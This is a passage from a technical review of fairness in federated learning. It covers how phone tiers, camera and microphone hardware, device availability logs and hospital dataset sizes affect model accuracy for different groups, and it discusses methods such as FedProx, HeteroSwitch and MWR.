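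The paper also does not report the average error for each tier, so it does not directly show who was worse off. The results suggest it was low-tier owners, since the gap grew when the low tier was missing from training and shrank when it supplied more of the data. Differences in movement would instead put high-tier owners at a disadvantage, because people who move more are generally harder to predict. The choice of days may have contributed to the result, since half of the test days fell on a weekend, when low-tier owners change their habits most, but only two of the nine training days did.

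### Central training was less fair too

The team also trained the same network on a single server using all the data. This central model had the lowest median error of all, 274 metres, but was 6.87% less fair than the federated baseline. If federated learning itself caused the gap between tiers, central training should have narrowed it, so the result suggests another cause.

The more likely cause is the mix of phones in the data. Changing that mix raised or lowered fairness by far more than 6.87%. Moving the training to a central server would therefore not help low-tier users if the data still came mostly from expensive phones. But federated learning on real phones can worsen the mix, because eligibility rules and deadlines exclude some phones that a central dataset might include. The operator's records had no such filter, although the team dropped phones with few recorded movements and phone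 models with fewer than 20 devices.

### Whether FedProx helps

Balancing tiers requires the server to know what kind of phone each client has. Without that information, Zanella and colleagues recommend FedProx, a variant of FedAvg from *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018). It accepts partly finished work from slow clients instead of discarding it, and it adds a penalty for moving far from the shared model. If $w^t$ is the current shared model and $\mathcal{L}_k$ is client $k$'s loss, the client minimises

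$$\mathcal{L}_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the model is a single number, now at 4, and a client's loss is the squared distance from 10. A client that trained to completion would move the model to 10 without FedProx's penalty, but only to 7 with the penalty at $\mu = 2$. The penalty limits how far any client can pull the model towards its own data. In the 2018 experiments, FedProx raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points when clients differed strongly, but those experiments did not examine gaps between groups of people.

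In the capital, FedProx improved fairness by 21.46% with the natural mix and slightly reduced the mean error. It narrowed the gaps between the high tier and the other two but left the gap between low and mid unchanged. There are two reasons to doubt that the penalty caused all of these changes. First, the team set $\mu$ to 0.001, which would stop the client at 9.997 instead of 10 in the one-number example, although a neural network can be more sensitive in some directions. Second, silos that all have the natural mix should differ little from one another, which leaves FedProx little to correct. Combining FedProx with balancing improved fairness less than balancing alone.

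The improvement is more convincing for the tiered silos, where clients actually differed. In the fully tiered version, FedProx removed almost all of the 37% loss of fairness. This agrees with *A Differentially Private Federated Proximal Optimization Framework for Customer Churn Prediction* (2026), which reports nearly equal performance for FedProx and FedAvg on telecom customers when clients differed only mildly. Even with a $\mu$ ten times as large, that paper describes the penalty's effect as relatively small.

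Another approach, personalisation, replaces the single shared model with a separate version for each client or cluster of clients. In *Friends in Unexpected Places*, Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024) tested several personalised methods on US census data and synthetic data, and found that personalisation alone can reduce unfairness between groups within a client. They compared groups defined by attributes such as sex, not by device tier.

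## Controlled tests of what different devices record

Device type would matter even if owners of cheap and expensive phones behaved alike. Two types of phone produce different images of the same dog because their lenses, sensors and software differ. A model trained mostly on images from one type may recognise the dog less well in images from the other. This can happen even when every phone takes part in every training round, since owners of the more common type still supply most of the images.

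A test has to keep the scene the same to separate the device's effect from differences in what people photograph. In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with nine phones.

### Nine phones and one screen

The team chose a high-, mid- and low-end phone from each of Samsung, LG and Google. They fixed each phone to a tripod in a dark room and photographed pictures on a monitor, so the subject, lighting and position did not vary. The pictures came from 12 classes in the public ImageNet collection, such as ambulances, accordions and orangutans, and the model's task was to classify them.

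The first experiment trained a model on images from one type of phone and tested it on images from all nine types. Accuracy was always highest on the type used for training, and on the others it was 1.0% to 50.7% lower. The smallest drop was from Google's Pixel 2 to its Pixel 5. The largest was from Samsung's Galaxy S9 to its S22, so phones from the same maker do not always produce similar images.

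| Phone | Tier | Average drop with a model from another phone | Share of clients in the mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S22 | High | 33.6% | 12% |
| Galaxy S9 | Mid | 13.8% | 27% |
| Galaxy S6 | Low | 20.3% | 38% |
| LG Velvet | High | 15.6% | 2% |
| LG G7 | Mid | 13.3% | 5% |
| LG G4 | Low | 21.7% | 8% |
| Pixel 5 | High | 21.2% | 1% |
| Pixel 2 | Mid | 18.3% | 3% |
| Nexus 5X | Low | 16.7% | 4% |

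### Sensor or software

A phone's camera sensor records raw light readings, and the phone's software turns them into a picture. The software removes noise, works out a full colour for each pixel, corrects the colours so that white objects look white (white balance), converts the colours to a standard range, adjusts brightness and contrast (tone), and compresses the file. Phones differ in how they do each step.

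Kim and colleagues repeated the test on the raw sensor readings to isolate the hardware. The average drop ranged from 32% to 56%, depending on the phone, compared with 13% to 34% for finished pictures. The phones' software therefore hides much of the difference between sensors.

To study the image-processing software, the researchers trained a model on images processed in one fixed way, then removed or replaced one step at a time in the test images. Accuracy fell most when they removed white balance (by 56.0%) or the tone adjustment (by 49.2%). Real phones differ less than this because they all make both corrections in some form, but the test shows which steps a remedy should target.

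### When most of the phones are Samsungs

For the mixed test, the team simulated 100 clients, split among the phones in the proportions shown in the table, and trained a model for 1,000 rounds, drawing 20 clients at random in each round. The Galaxy S9 and S6 together made up 65% of clients. Accuracy on the other seven phones was 3.2% to 16.9% lower than on these two. Selection was random, so unequal participation does not explain the gap.

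Accuracy on a phone's images seems to depend on how closely they resemble those from the phones that dominate training, not only on how common the phone is. The S22 was the third most common phone but had the lowest accuracy. The single-phone tests suggest why, since models trained only on the S9 lost 51% of their accuracy on the S22, and those trained only on the S6 lost 44%.

If older Samsung phones dominate training, people with expensive phones may get the worse model, contrary to the usual expectation that owners of cheap phones lose out. Models trained on the S9 or S6 alone lost an average of 31% on the three high-end phones but 19% on the other two low-end ones. Training on newer phones can also harm owners of older ones, since a model trained on the S22 lost 36% on the S6. Eligibility rules that favour newer phones would push a real system towards this second outcome.

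Kim and colleagues knew which phone took each picture, but their data did not link phones to owners. Inferring a gap between income or age groups from a gap between phones therefore requires an assumption about who owns which phone, and in the European capital that Zanella and colleagues studied, the link between device tier and neighbourhood deprivation was small. The phones' shares are also approximate, because they combine each maker's market share with a general distribution of phone performance. The S6 therefore represents all low-end Samsung phones, and no iPhones are included.

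The team also left out one phone type at a time and compared the result with training on all nine in equal numbers. Accuracy on the S9 fell when its images were missing, but accuracy on the S6, Nexus 5X and G4 generally rose when theirs were. These older phones have lower resolution and simpler processing, and perhaps the model learned more from sharper images. Avent and colleagues suggested counting how often each kind of phone contributes as a proxy for bias, but that would have wrongly flagged these three phones as disadvantaged.

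### Varying the images on familiar phones

The team's remedy, also called HeteroSwitch, makes clients with familiar images train on more varied ones. It does not require information about which phone a client has.

1. The server keeps a running average of clients' training loss, made up of 90% of the latest value and 10% of the previous average, and sends it out with the model.
2. Before training, each client measures the model's loss on its own images. If this is below the running average, the model has probably already learned that kind of image, and the client goes on to the next steps. Otherwise it trains normally, so the model can learn what is distinctive about its images.
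3. A client with familiar images changes their colour and brightness at random. It multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors near 1, and raises each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a random power between 0.1 and 1.9. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 can end up anywhere from 0.27 to 0.93.
4. The client also averages the model's parameters over all its training batches. If its training loss is still below the running average at the end, it returns these averaged parameters instead of the final ones. The averaging is meant to make the model less sensitive to any one version of the images.

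The colour factors ranged only from 0.999 to 1.001, a change too small to see, so nearly all the benefit of the third step probably comes from the changes in brightness.

| Method | Average accuracy | Variance across phones | Lowest accuracy on an unseen phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.01% | 8.63 | 61.17% |
| Changed images for every client | 66.81% | 2.58 | 63.83% |
| Changed images and averaged parameters for every client | 66.29% | 2.74 | 64.50% |
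| HeteroSwitch | 67.38% | 1.77 | 64.71% |
| q-FedAvg, which gives clients with high loss more weight | 64.95% | 5.40 | 59.38% |

HeteroSwitch cut the variance in accuracy across phones by 79.5%, lowering the standard deviation from about 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Changing every client's images was enough to achieve most of this reduction, so choosing which clients' images to change added comparatively little. q-FedAvg made accuracy more even across the phones used in training but did worse than FedAvg on a phone left out of training.

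The results varied with the neural network. With ShuffleNet, the variance fell from 10.92 to 4.24, but average accuracy also fell, from 67.09% to 64.76%. With SqueezeNet, FedAvg learned nothing. Its accuracy was 8.33%, the same as guessing among 12 classes, but because its variance was zero, it would count as perfectly fair if fairness were measured by variance alone.

The gain was much smaller on FLAIR, a collection of real users' photographs from more than a thousand types of device. HeteroSwitch reduced the variance by 6.3%, from 265.79 to 249.02, and average precision barely changed. This may be because people also photograph different things. A client with low loss in the laboratory probably had a familiar kind of phone, but in FLAIR it may have had easy pictures instead.

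### Noise as a stand-in for weak sensors

In *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Devices*, Selialia, Chandio and Anwar (2024) simulated poor sensors by adding random noise to public images of objects (CIFAR10), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and digits (two datasets). In the CIFAR10 test, five clients had equal amounts of data, and two of them had noisy images in both training and testing. The server used every client in every round.

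Their "groups" were image classes, such as types of object, not groups of people. For each client, they measured the share of each class's images that the model recognised and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. The table gives this gap in percentage points for CIFAR10. MWR is the team's remedy.

| Noise on two clients | Method | Gap on clean clients | Gap on noisy clients |
|---|---|---|---|
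| None | FedAvg | 20 | 20 |
| Variance 0.08 | FedAvg | 28 | 40 |
| Variance 0.08 | MWR | 25 | 30 |
| Variance 0.11 | FedAvg | 31 | 46 |
| Variance 0.11 | MWR | 29 | 33 |

Noise widened the gap most on the clients that had it, but it also widened the gap on clean clients, which shared the same model. Nearly all the lost accuracy was in the worst-recognised class. On noisy clients, the model's accuracy on that class fell from 72% to 54% at the lower noise level, while its accuracy on the best-recognised class stayed above 90%. If a weak camera affects images of people similarly, it could most harm those the model already recognises poorly, but this experiment did not test that.

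MWR gives more weight to classes with high loss. At the start, each client uses a simple classifier to estimate how likely its images are to belong to each class, and the server averages these estimates into a figure $p_g$ for each class $g$. The client then multiplies the loss on that class by

$$w_g = \frac{\lambda_g}{p_g}, \qquad \lambda_g \leftarrow \lambda_g\, e^{\eta \ell_g},$$

where $\ell_g$ is the current loss on the class and $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.009, and the loss stays at 2 for one class and 0.5 for another. After 40 rounds, the weight of the harder class has grown 1.7 times as much as the other's. A penalty on large parameters keeps the model from overfitting to the heavily weighted classes, and a threshold guards against a large loss of accuracy on the best class.

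At the lower noise level, MWR removed half of the gap that noise had added on the noisy clients. At the higher level, another method, TERM, had a smaller gap than MWR on clean clients (23 points against 29). Random noise is a rough substitute for real hardware because it doesn't imitate colour or tone processing, which Kim and colleagues found mattered most between phones.

### Microphones and wearable sensors

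Cough recordings show a similar effect. *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues, 2026) used a Zambian dataset in which three phones and an audio recorder often captured the same person's coughs at once. The team trained models centrally to detect tuberculosis. The models generally performed worse on a device they had not been trained on. When tested on the recorder, models trained on a single phone had an AUC of 0.675, 0.655 or 0.725, depending on the phone, and training on all three phones gave 0.732. Mixing devices still helped when the team held the number of training samples constant. But the AUC from all three phones was only 0.007 higher than from the best single phone, so much of the benefit came from avoiding the risk of training only on a worse phone.

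*Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) tested a baseline model for a competition to identify places such as parks and metro stations from their sound. On recordings made in parallel on different devices, the model was right 62.8% of the time for a high-quality recorder and 53% to 54% for two consumer devices. Tuning a separate version for each known device raised accuracy on the consumer devices to 56% and 59%, but did not improve accuracy on unseen devices, which was as low as 42.6%.

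A cheaper microphone isn't necessarily worse for the model. *Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings* (2025) describes a laboratory test of two identical-looking USB recorders, in which speech analysis scored 45% with the $21 recorder and 68% with the $14 one. For some tasks the microphone hardly matters. *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions* (2025) describes a test of car microphones in which the differences between them didn't appear to affect speech recognition.

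Wearable sensors also differ between devices. In *HeteroWear*, Mohammadpour and Shaeri (2026) trained models to recognise activities such as walking from motion sensor data, and tested them on types of phone or watch missing from the labelled training data. On a dataset built to study such differences, first training on unlabelled data from seven other collections raised the score (1 is perfect) from 0.676 to 0.755 on one unseen device and from 0.703 to 0.771 on another. This suggests that exposure to varied hardware helps, although the dataset has only nine people and each result comes from a single run.

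Kim and colleagues tested federated learning on heart recordings from four types of sensor. FedAvg's heart-rate predictions for the same person differed by an average of 31.8% between sensors. A version of HeteroSwitch that randomly filtered the signals cut this to 18.3%.

### When a cheap device lacks the sensor

Some devices cannot take certain measurements at all. Yune and colleagues studied simulated homes in which the basic tier had a scale and a blood-pressure cuff, while the top tier also had a glucose monitor. They trained a diabetes model on US health survey data. The AUC was 0.771 when training used only the measurements available in every home, and 0.910 when it used all the measurements and averaged each parameter only over homes that could measure the corresponding feature.

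That improvement would go mainly to homes with the top tier. The test records included every measurement, but a basic home has no glucose reading to give the model, and no method of combining updates can supply one. With only the measurements such a home can take, AUC was still about 0.77. The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between tiers, because it replaced the glucose monitor with a laboratory blood test that doctors use to diagnose diabetes.

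### When the device gives away the group

Outside controlled tests, the effects of devices are often hard to separate from differences between people. *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026) analyses a lung-sound dataset in which 122 of 126 patients used only one device. One of the four devices recorded 63% of the breathing cycles but more than 80% of those labelled as crackles, a sign of disease. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising the device.

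In the cough study, Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in another dataset, which covers several countries with different phones and tuberculosis rates. They closely reproduced the best entry from a public competition and examined its predictions for people without the disease. The average predicted probability of tuberculosis for these people was 12 percentage points higher for each 10-point difference in their country's tuberculosis rate. At a single cut-off, the model would label nearly everyone from a high-rate country as ill. Balancing the training data by country and ignoring the highest frequencies reduced the increase to about 3 points.

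## Simulations driven by real phone logs

Few researchers can experiment on a company's phones, so most simulate federated learning on a server. In a trace-driven simulation, logs from real phones determine when each simulated client can train, and measured speeds determine how long training takes. A public dataset supplies the training examples. Researchers can then compare a model trained with realistic simulated phones to one trained with ideal ones.

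Suppose a log shows that an idle phone started charging at 23:10, joined wi-fi at 23:40 and came off the charger at 06:30. The simulated client can train from 23:40 to 06:30. If the server selects it at 06:27, its update counts if downloading the model, training and uploading take two minutes, but it drops out if they take five.

*Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), led from Peking University, was the first large study of this kind. Its logs came from a keyboard app with users mainly in Southeast Asia and Latin America, and covered 136,000 phones for a week from 31 January 2020. The app recorded every change in charging, battery level, network and screen lock. The data on speed were much more limited. The team timed training on three phone models, matched the other models in the logs (more than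 one thousand) to those three, and took connection speeds from 30 volunteers.

The simulations used four datasets: handwritten characters, celebrity photographs, Reddit comments, and text typed in the keyboard app itself. In the ideal setting, every client was always available and had the same mid-range phone. Each client's examples were the same in both settings.

### Longer training and uneven contributions

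Training took 1.15 to 2.32 times as long with realistic phones as with ideal ones, and 1.74 times as long on average. Relative to its level with ideal phones, accuracy fell by an average of 0.5% on photographs, 2.3% on handwriting, 4% on Reddit comments and 9.2% on the keyboard text. The keyboard model predicted only about 8% to 10% of words correctly even with ideal phones, so its 9.2% fall is less than one percentage point.

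Contributions also became more uneven. The most active 30% of clients did 54% of the computation in the ideal setting and 81% with real logs. More than 30% of clients had not trained at all when the model reached its target accuracy. Reaching that accuracy took only 6 to 24 hours, so a phone that charges every other night could easily have missed the whole job. A longer job would reach more phones, though training for Google's Japanese keyboard model still missed most of the available ones.

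Yang and colleagues distinguished two problems, device failure and participation bias. Device failure occurs when a selected phone does not return its update in time. This happened to 11.6% of selected phones on average, even with the deadline that made training fastest. Participation bias occurs when some phones are available, and so selected, less often than others. To separate the effects of availability and hardware, the team let only one of them vary at a time.

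| What varied | Accuracy, keyboard text | Training time, keyboard text | Accuracy, handwriting | Training time, handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | −9.5% | 1.72 times | −1.1% | 2.34 times |
| Hardware | −0.4% | 1.26 times | −0.1% | 2.62 times |

Differences in hardware and availability both slowed training. Hardware differences caused most of the failures but had little effect on accuracy, while availability differences caused most of the participation bias and nearly all the loss of accuracy.

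Connection speed mattered less than one might expect. Most phones exchanged a model of about 50 MB with the server in under 30 seconds, while training took one to five minutes, and compressing the updates rarely saved time. But the simulated phones trained only on wi-fi, so the phone of a person without wi-fi counts as never available. Part of the effect of poor connections is therefore attributed to availability.

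### Lower accuracy without a wider spread

The team wrote that realistic conditions "undermined fairness". They based this partly on results for q-FedAvg, which gives more weight to clients with high loss. With ideal phones, q-FedAvg reduced the variance in accuracy across clients by 26.3% on handwriting and 10.5% on keyboard text. With real logs, the reductions were 21.7% and 3.7%.

With ordinary FedAvg, however, accuracy became slightly more even across clients when the phones were realistic.

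| Accuracy across clients, FedAvg | Handwriting, ideal | Handwriting, real logs | Keyboard text, ideal | Keyboard text, real logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 82.13% | 81.22% | 8.15% | 7.47% |
| 10th percentile | 61.1% | 61.1% | 2.33% | 2.27% |
| 90th percentile | 97.2% | 94.9% | 13.5% | 12.3% |
| Variance (× 10⁻⁴) | 213 | 203 | 19 | 16.2 |

The best-served clients lost the most accuracy and the worst-served lost almost none, so very uneven participation did not make accuracy more uneven. One likely reason is that the team assigned logs to clients at random, so clients with unusual data were no more likely than others to be absent.

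### Slow phones against absent phones

Abdelmoniem, Ho and colleagues (2022) used the same simulator, FLASH, and the same logs for a much broader test in *Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments*. They ran about 1,500 configurations on five benchmarks: handwriting, celebrity photographs, Reddit comments, Shakespeare's plays and synthetic data. They compared ideal phones with phones that varied only in availability, only in device and connection speed, or in both.

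They measured fairness with Jain's index, which network engineers use to check how evenly connections share bandwidth. If $x_i$ is the model's accuracy on client $i$ and there are $N$ clients, the index is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\right)^2}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^2}.$$

Jain's fairness index, $J$, equals 1 when accuracy is the same for every client, and $1/N$ when the model works for only one of the $N$ clients. Suppose accuracy is 0.9 for three clients and 0.3 for a fourth. The sum is 3.0 and the sum of squares is 2.52, so $J = 3.0^2/(4 \times 2.52) \approx 0.89$. The index would be the same whichever client had the low accuracy, so it does not show whether the users with low accuracy belong to the same group.

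| What varied | Accuracy fell by a factor of | Jain's index fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 1.1 to 3.9 | 1 to 2.2 |
| Phone and connection speed | 1.13 to 4.1 | 1 to 1.96 |

In the mildest cases, accuracy fell by about a tenth and fairness did not change. In the worst case, accuracy fell by a factor of 4.6. These figures exclude runs in which training broke down. The experiments covered many deliberately varied settings, so the worst results show what could happen in a badly configured system, and a typical loss is much smaller. With realistic phones, half of all experiments kept at least 88% of the ideal accuracy.

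Part of the fall in Jain's index may reflect lower average accuracy. The index can also be written as $1/(1+\sigma^2/\mu^2)$, where $\mu$ is the average accuracy across clients and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the clients' accuracies stay equally spread out, with $\sigma$ at 0.15, but the average drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the index falls from 0.97 to 0.88. The Peking University team's averages and variances give an index of about 0.97 for handwriting and 0.78 for keyboard text, with both ideal and realistic phones.

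Abdelmoniem and colleagues concluded that slow phones and connections generally did more harm than unavailability, whereas the Peking University team had found the opposite for accuracy. The deadlines probably explain much of the disagreement. Abdelmoniem's team set deadlines just long enough for about 80% of clients to report on average, and discarded any round in which fewer than 80% did. On average, 55% of their simulated phones were low-end, so slow phones could cause whole rounds to be discarded. Longer deadlines raised accuracy, especially when phone speeds varied, until the benefit levelled off. Starting more clients per round did not help, and it made accuracy much worse when speeds varied.

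Availability mattered more on the Reddit data, which had only 813 clients, and on the photographs and synthetic data, where clients held few examples. Shakespeare was another exception, where the limit on examples per client mattered most because clients had more text than they could process in time. Heavy users' phones similarly ran late in Meta's production system.

### Whether the early findings held

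Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, in *FLHetBench* (2024), filled the largest gap in the earlier data by collecting speeds for about 10,000 popular devices. They combined these with the Peking University logs and tested 16 mixtures of device speeds and availability, from mild to severe. When the server enforced a deadline, availability had the larger effect on final accuracy. When the server waited for clients to finish, slow devices dominated the training time. These results agree with the original study, but only the speed result is a new test, because both studies used the same availability data.

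In the same simulations, slow devices lowered accuracy by missing deadlines. Across 21 sets of devices, the standard deviation of device speed was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy, with correlations of −0.07 and 0.03 on two datasets. A score based on how often clients finished in time had correlations of 0.81 and 0.77. Counting how many updates arrive from old phones is therefore a better way for developers to check whether those phones are at a disadvantage than measuring the range of hardware.

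The score comes from mock rounds without any training. If client $i$ finishes $S_i$ times and would finish $S^\star$ times under ideal conditions, it is

$$\frac{\log\left(1+\sum_i \min(S_i, S^\star)\right)}{\log\left(1+N S^\star\right)}.$$

The cap at $S^\star$ stops very active clients from making up for absent ones. Because of the logarithms, a moderate score can mean a large loss of updates. If ideal conditions would give 1,000 completed updates, a score of 0.86 means about 380 and a score of 0.56 only about 48.

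On everyday photographs, FedAvg's accuracy was 23.5% at a score of 0.86, 17.4% at 0.73 and 14.8% at 0.56. FedBuff, the asynchronous algorithm that Meta used, stayed between 15.9% and 17.1%. It was less sensitive to the phones' condition, but much less accurate than FedAvg under mild conditions.

Garg, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Client Availability in Federated Learning* that low availability can stop training altogether. They simulated 300 clients, of which only 12% to 22% were available at any time. When the server did not know which clients were available, accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes, for more than five hours. Some rounds stalled for nearly three hours. When the server had perfect knowledge of the logs, the same methods reached at least 46%. Google's system avoids much of this problem because phones report to the server only when they are ready.

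*Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (Garg, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports average availability of between 15% and roughly 50% of clients in several production systems and public logs. These sources may overlap. The 2025 study attributes its logs to a project called MobiPerf, but they cover seven days and more than 130,000 devices, which closely matches the Peking University data. If they are the same logs, much of this research depends on one week's use of one keyboard app.

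Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure*, found that of 1,000 phones from the Peking University logs, 213 were available less than 5% of the time and more than 600 were available less than half the time. They also simulated ten clients to compare phones becoming unavailable independently with phones becoming unavailable together, as those on the same network or in the same time zone might. When phones were unavailable together, whole groups of image classes were lost too.

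Average accuracy did not show this loss. In one test with independent failures, each client held a single class and nine of the ten clients were unavailable. Measured accuracy was 85%, compared with 73.5% when all ten were present, because the test left out classes that no available client held. An operator who tests a model only on available phones could overestimate its accuracy in the same way. In a later experiment, Behfar and Mortier also counted a client as failed if a signal took more than 100 milliseconds to reach it and return. A real system with that rule would tend to exclude people on slow or distant networks, however good their phones.

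Most of these simulations do not model memory. *Emulating Heterogeneous Client Execution in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that replaying logs does not reproduce out-of-memory failures. A phone that could never train the model appears in the simulation as a slow phone that sometimes succeeds.

### What random pairing removes

The Peking University team published the phone logs but, for privacy reasons, not the text that the same people had typed. Researchers who reuse the logs must therefore pair them with other people's data, and they usually do so at random. *RIFLES* (2025) assigns both availability and hardware at random. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) uses the Peking University logs to test a method of choosing clients, with image data artificially divided so that each client has two classes.

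The two-group example from the theory section shows the effect of shuffling the logs. Group A is 60% of the population and its clients take part with probability 0.5; group B is 40% and its clients take part with probability 0.2. B supplies 21% of the updates and has a loss of about 62, compared with 36 if everyone took part equally often. After shuffling, each client in either group has a 60% chance of receiving a log with participation probability 0.5 and a 40% chance of receiving one with 0.2. The average participation probability is then 0.38 in both groups, so B supplies 40% of the updates and its loss returns to 36.

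The shuffle leaves participation exactly as uneven across clients as before, because the logs are the same. The simulation would correctly show that some clients take part far more often than others, but would wrongly suggest that this does B no harm. In a small simulation, the groups would still differ by chance, but with 100 clients the typical difference in their average participation would be about 0.03, a tenth of the real difference.

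The Peking University team checked whether randomly pairing logs with data affected their results. Using the keyboard text, they trained once with each phone's own log and once with shuffled logs. The difference in accuracy was trivial compared with the difference between realistic and ideal phones. This is some evidence that, among this app's users, charging habits and typing were only weakly related. But the check covered only one dataset and measured only overall accuracy, which can hardly change even when one group loses a lot of accuracy, as low-tier users did in Maeng and colleagues' Taobao simulation.

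Shuffling can also separate a phone's speed from its availability. Abdelmoniem and colleagues drew hardware at random and took availability from a user's log, so a worn-out phone's log was no more likely than a new phone's to be paired with a slow processor. Suppose old phones are available 20% of the time and finish half their rounds, while new phones are available 50% of the time and finish 90%. Their inclusion probabilities are 0.10 and 0.45, a ratio of 4.5. If a simulator assigns speed and availability separately, the average probabilities are 0.175 for phones with old processors and 0.315 for phones with new ones, and the ratio falls to 1.8.

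Some researchers use a formula to restore a link between availability and data. Xiang and colleagues made each client's availability depend on which image classes it held, and they describe such links as common in earlier work. This approach can test whether a method copes with the problem, but it can't measure how large the problem is on real phones, because the researchers choose the strength of the link.

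Random pairing affects the findings on training time least, because a round's length depends on how many phones are ready and how fast they are, whatever data they hold. The finding that a minority of phones does most of the training also stands, and the true imbalance may be greater if slow phones are also rarely available. These simulations are most likely to understate harm to particular groups, so the small losses in average accuracy and the nearly unchanged spread across clients are weak evidence that no group was harmed.

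The Peking University team's logs record each phone's model, and its keyboard text came from the same users. The team could have run a better test by comparing accuracy on cheap and expensive phones, first with each phone's own log and then with shuffled logs. This would have shown how much random pairing reduces the measured gap.

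## Dataset size and location when institutions are the clients

When the clients are hospitals, banks or regional bodies instead of phones, nearly all of them take part in every round. Dropping one would exclude a whole institution's data, so the server usually waits for slow institutions. They delay the project but keep their influence on the model. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a 2026 review, describes a skin-cancer study in which experiments took several days because the images were large and the institutions' computing resources varied.

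An institution's chance of being included therefore depends almost entirely on whether it enrols. Once it joins, its influence under FedAvg depends mainly on how much data it holds.

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. Taik and colleagues found that papers on group fairness often cite finance as a motivation, but their experiments typically use general-purpose datasets divided into artificial clients.

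### One large hospital and four small ones

Suppose a city hospital with 6,000 patients and four rural hospitals with 500 patients each train a model together. FedAvg gives the city hospital 75% of the weight and each rural hospital 6.25%. As in the earlier two-group example, the model is a single number and the loss is its squared distance from the best value, which is 0 for the city hospital and 10 for the rural ones.

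| Weighting | Model's value | City hospital's loss | Rural hospitals' loss | Average over patients | Average over hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By dataset size | 2.5 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 18.75 | 46.25 |
| Equal | 8 | 64 | 4 | 49 | 16 |

Weighting hospitals by dataset size lets the one city hospital outweigh the four rural ones. Weighting them equally makes each rural patient count twelve times as much as a city patient and leaves the average patient much worse off.

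Equal weighting also has a cost when the hospitals' patients are all alike. Both rules then aim for the same value, but equal weighting relies more on small samples, which are noisier. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ patients and weight $w_k$, the average is as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2/n_k}$$

patients who all count equally. Weighting by size gives the full 8,000. Equal weighting gives about 3,060, as if the hospitals had thrown away more than 60% of their data.

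In *Exploring the limits of localization*, Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules on real patient data. They predicted kidney injury after heart surgery, using 43,926 training cases from 23 US hospitals. Each hospital had its own model, and the team averaged the models' predictions, weighting them either equally or by each hospital's number of cases. The table shows the AUC.

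| Outcome and test patients | Equal weights | Weights by size |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury, later patients | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Most severe injury, later patients | 0.838 | 0.884 |
| Any injury, four new hospitals | 0.843 | 0.866 |
| Most severe injury, four new hospitals | 0.879 | 0.929 |

Equal weighting did worse than weighting by size even at the four hospitals that had supplied no training data, so the benefit of weighting by size was not limited to the large hospitals' own patients. The difference was greatest for the most severe injury, which only 975 training patients had. Some small hospitals must have seen very few such cases, yet under equal weighting their models counted as much as any other. FedAvg averages parameters instead of predictions, so the size of the effect could differ.

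A dominant site can even help the others. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) trained models to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. With 800 scans in total, training across one site with 450 scans and seven with 50 each gave an AUC of about 0.90, compared with 0.86 for eight sites with 100 each. The difference shrank as the total number of scans grew. But the study created its sites by dividing one dataset, so the large site's patients were much like those at the other sites. The result shows that unequal size is harmless, or even useful, when sites have similar patients.

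### Two hospitals in Florida

Ren, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, studied two hospitals, one in Gainesville and one in Jacksonville. Gainesville supplied training data from 51,953 surgeries and Jacksonville from 18,502, which gives Gainesville 74% of the weight. African Americans made up 14% of patients in Gainesville and 35% in Jacksonville. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, covered 16% of patients in Gainesville and 40% in Jacksonville.

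For eight of nine complications, the federated model's AUC at each hospital was close to that of a model trained on the pooled data. The exception was a long stay in intensive care. For that outcome, the federated model's AUC in Jacksonville was 0.87, lower than the 0.89 of both the pooled model and the hospital's own model. In Gainesville, the federated model did slightly better than the pooled one.

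Dataset size explains only part of the federated model's weaker performance in Jacksonville. When the team discarded Gainesville surgeries until the two hospitals had equal amounts of data, Jacksonville's AUC rose to 0.89, which suggests that Gainesville's larger weight had been lowering it. Gainesville's performance fell markedly, but it had also lost almost two-thirds of its data, so the test exaggerates the harm from changing the weights alone. However, the pooled data had the same imbalance and the pooled model did well in Jacksonville, so something about training separately must have contributed too. One possible cause is record-keeping, since the code for the main procedure was missing for 36% of Jacksonville's surgeries and only 5% of Gainesville's.

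Giving Jacksonville more weight would also be an imprecise way to help African American patients. Gainesville has slightly more of them than Jacksonville (5,474 against 5,158), although they are a smaller share of its patients. Weighting the hospitals equally would raise African American patients' share of the total weight only from about 20% to 24%, and could reduce accuracy for all patients in Gainesville, including African American patients. Within each hospital, Ren and colleagues found no significant difference by race for most complications. The exceptions were sepsis in Gainesville and death in hospital at both sites.

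### Where small sites gained

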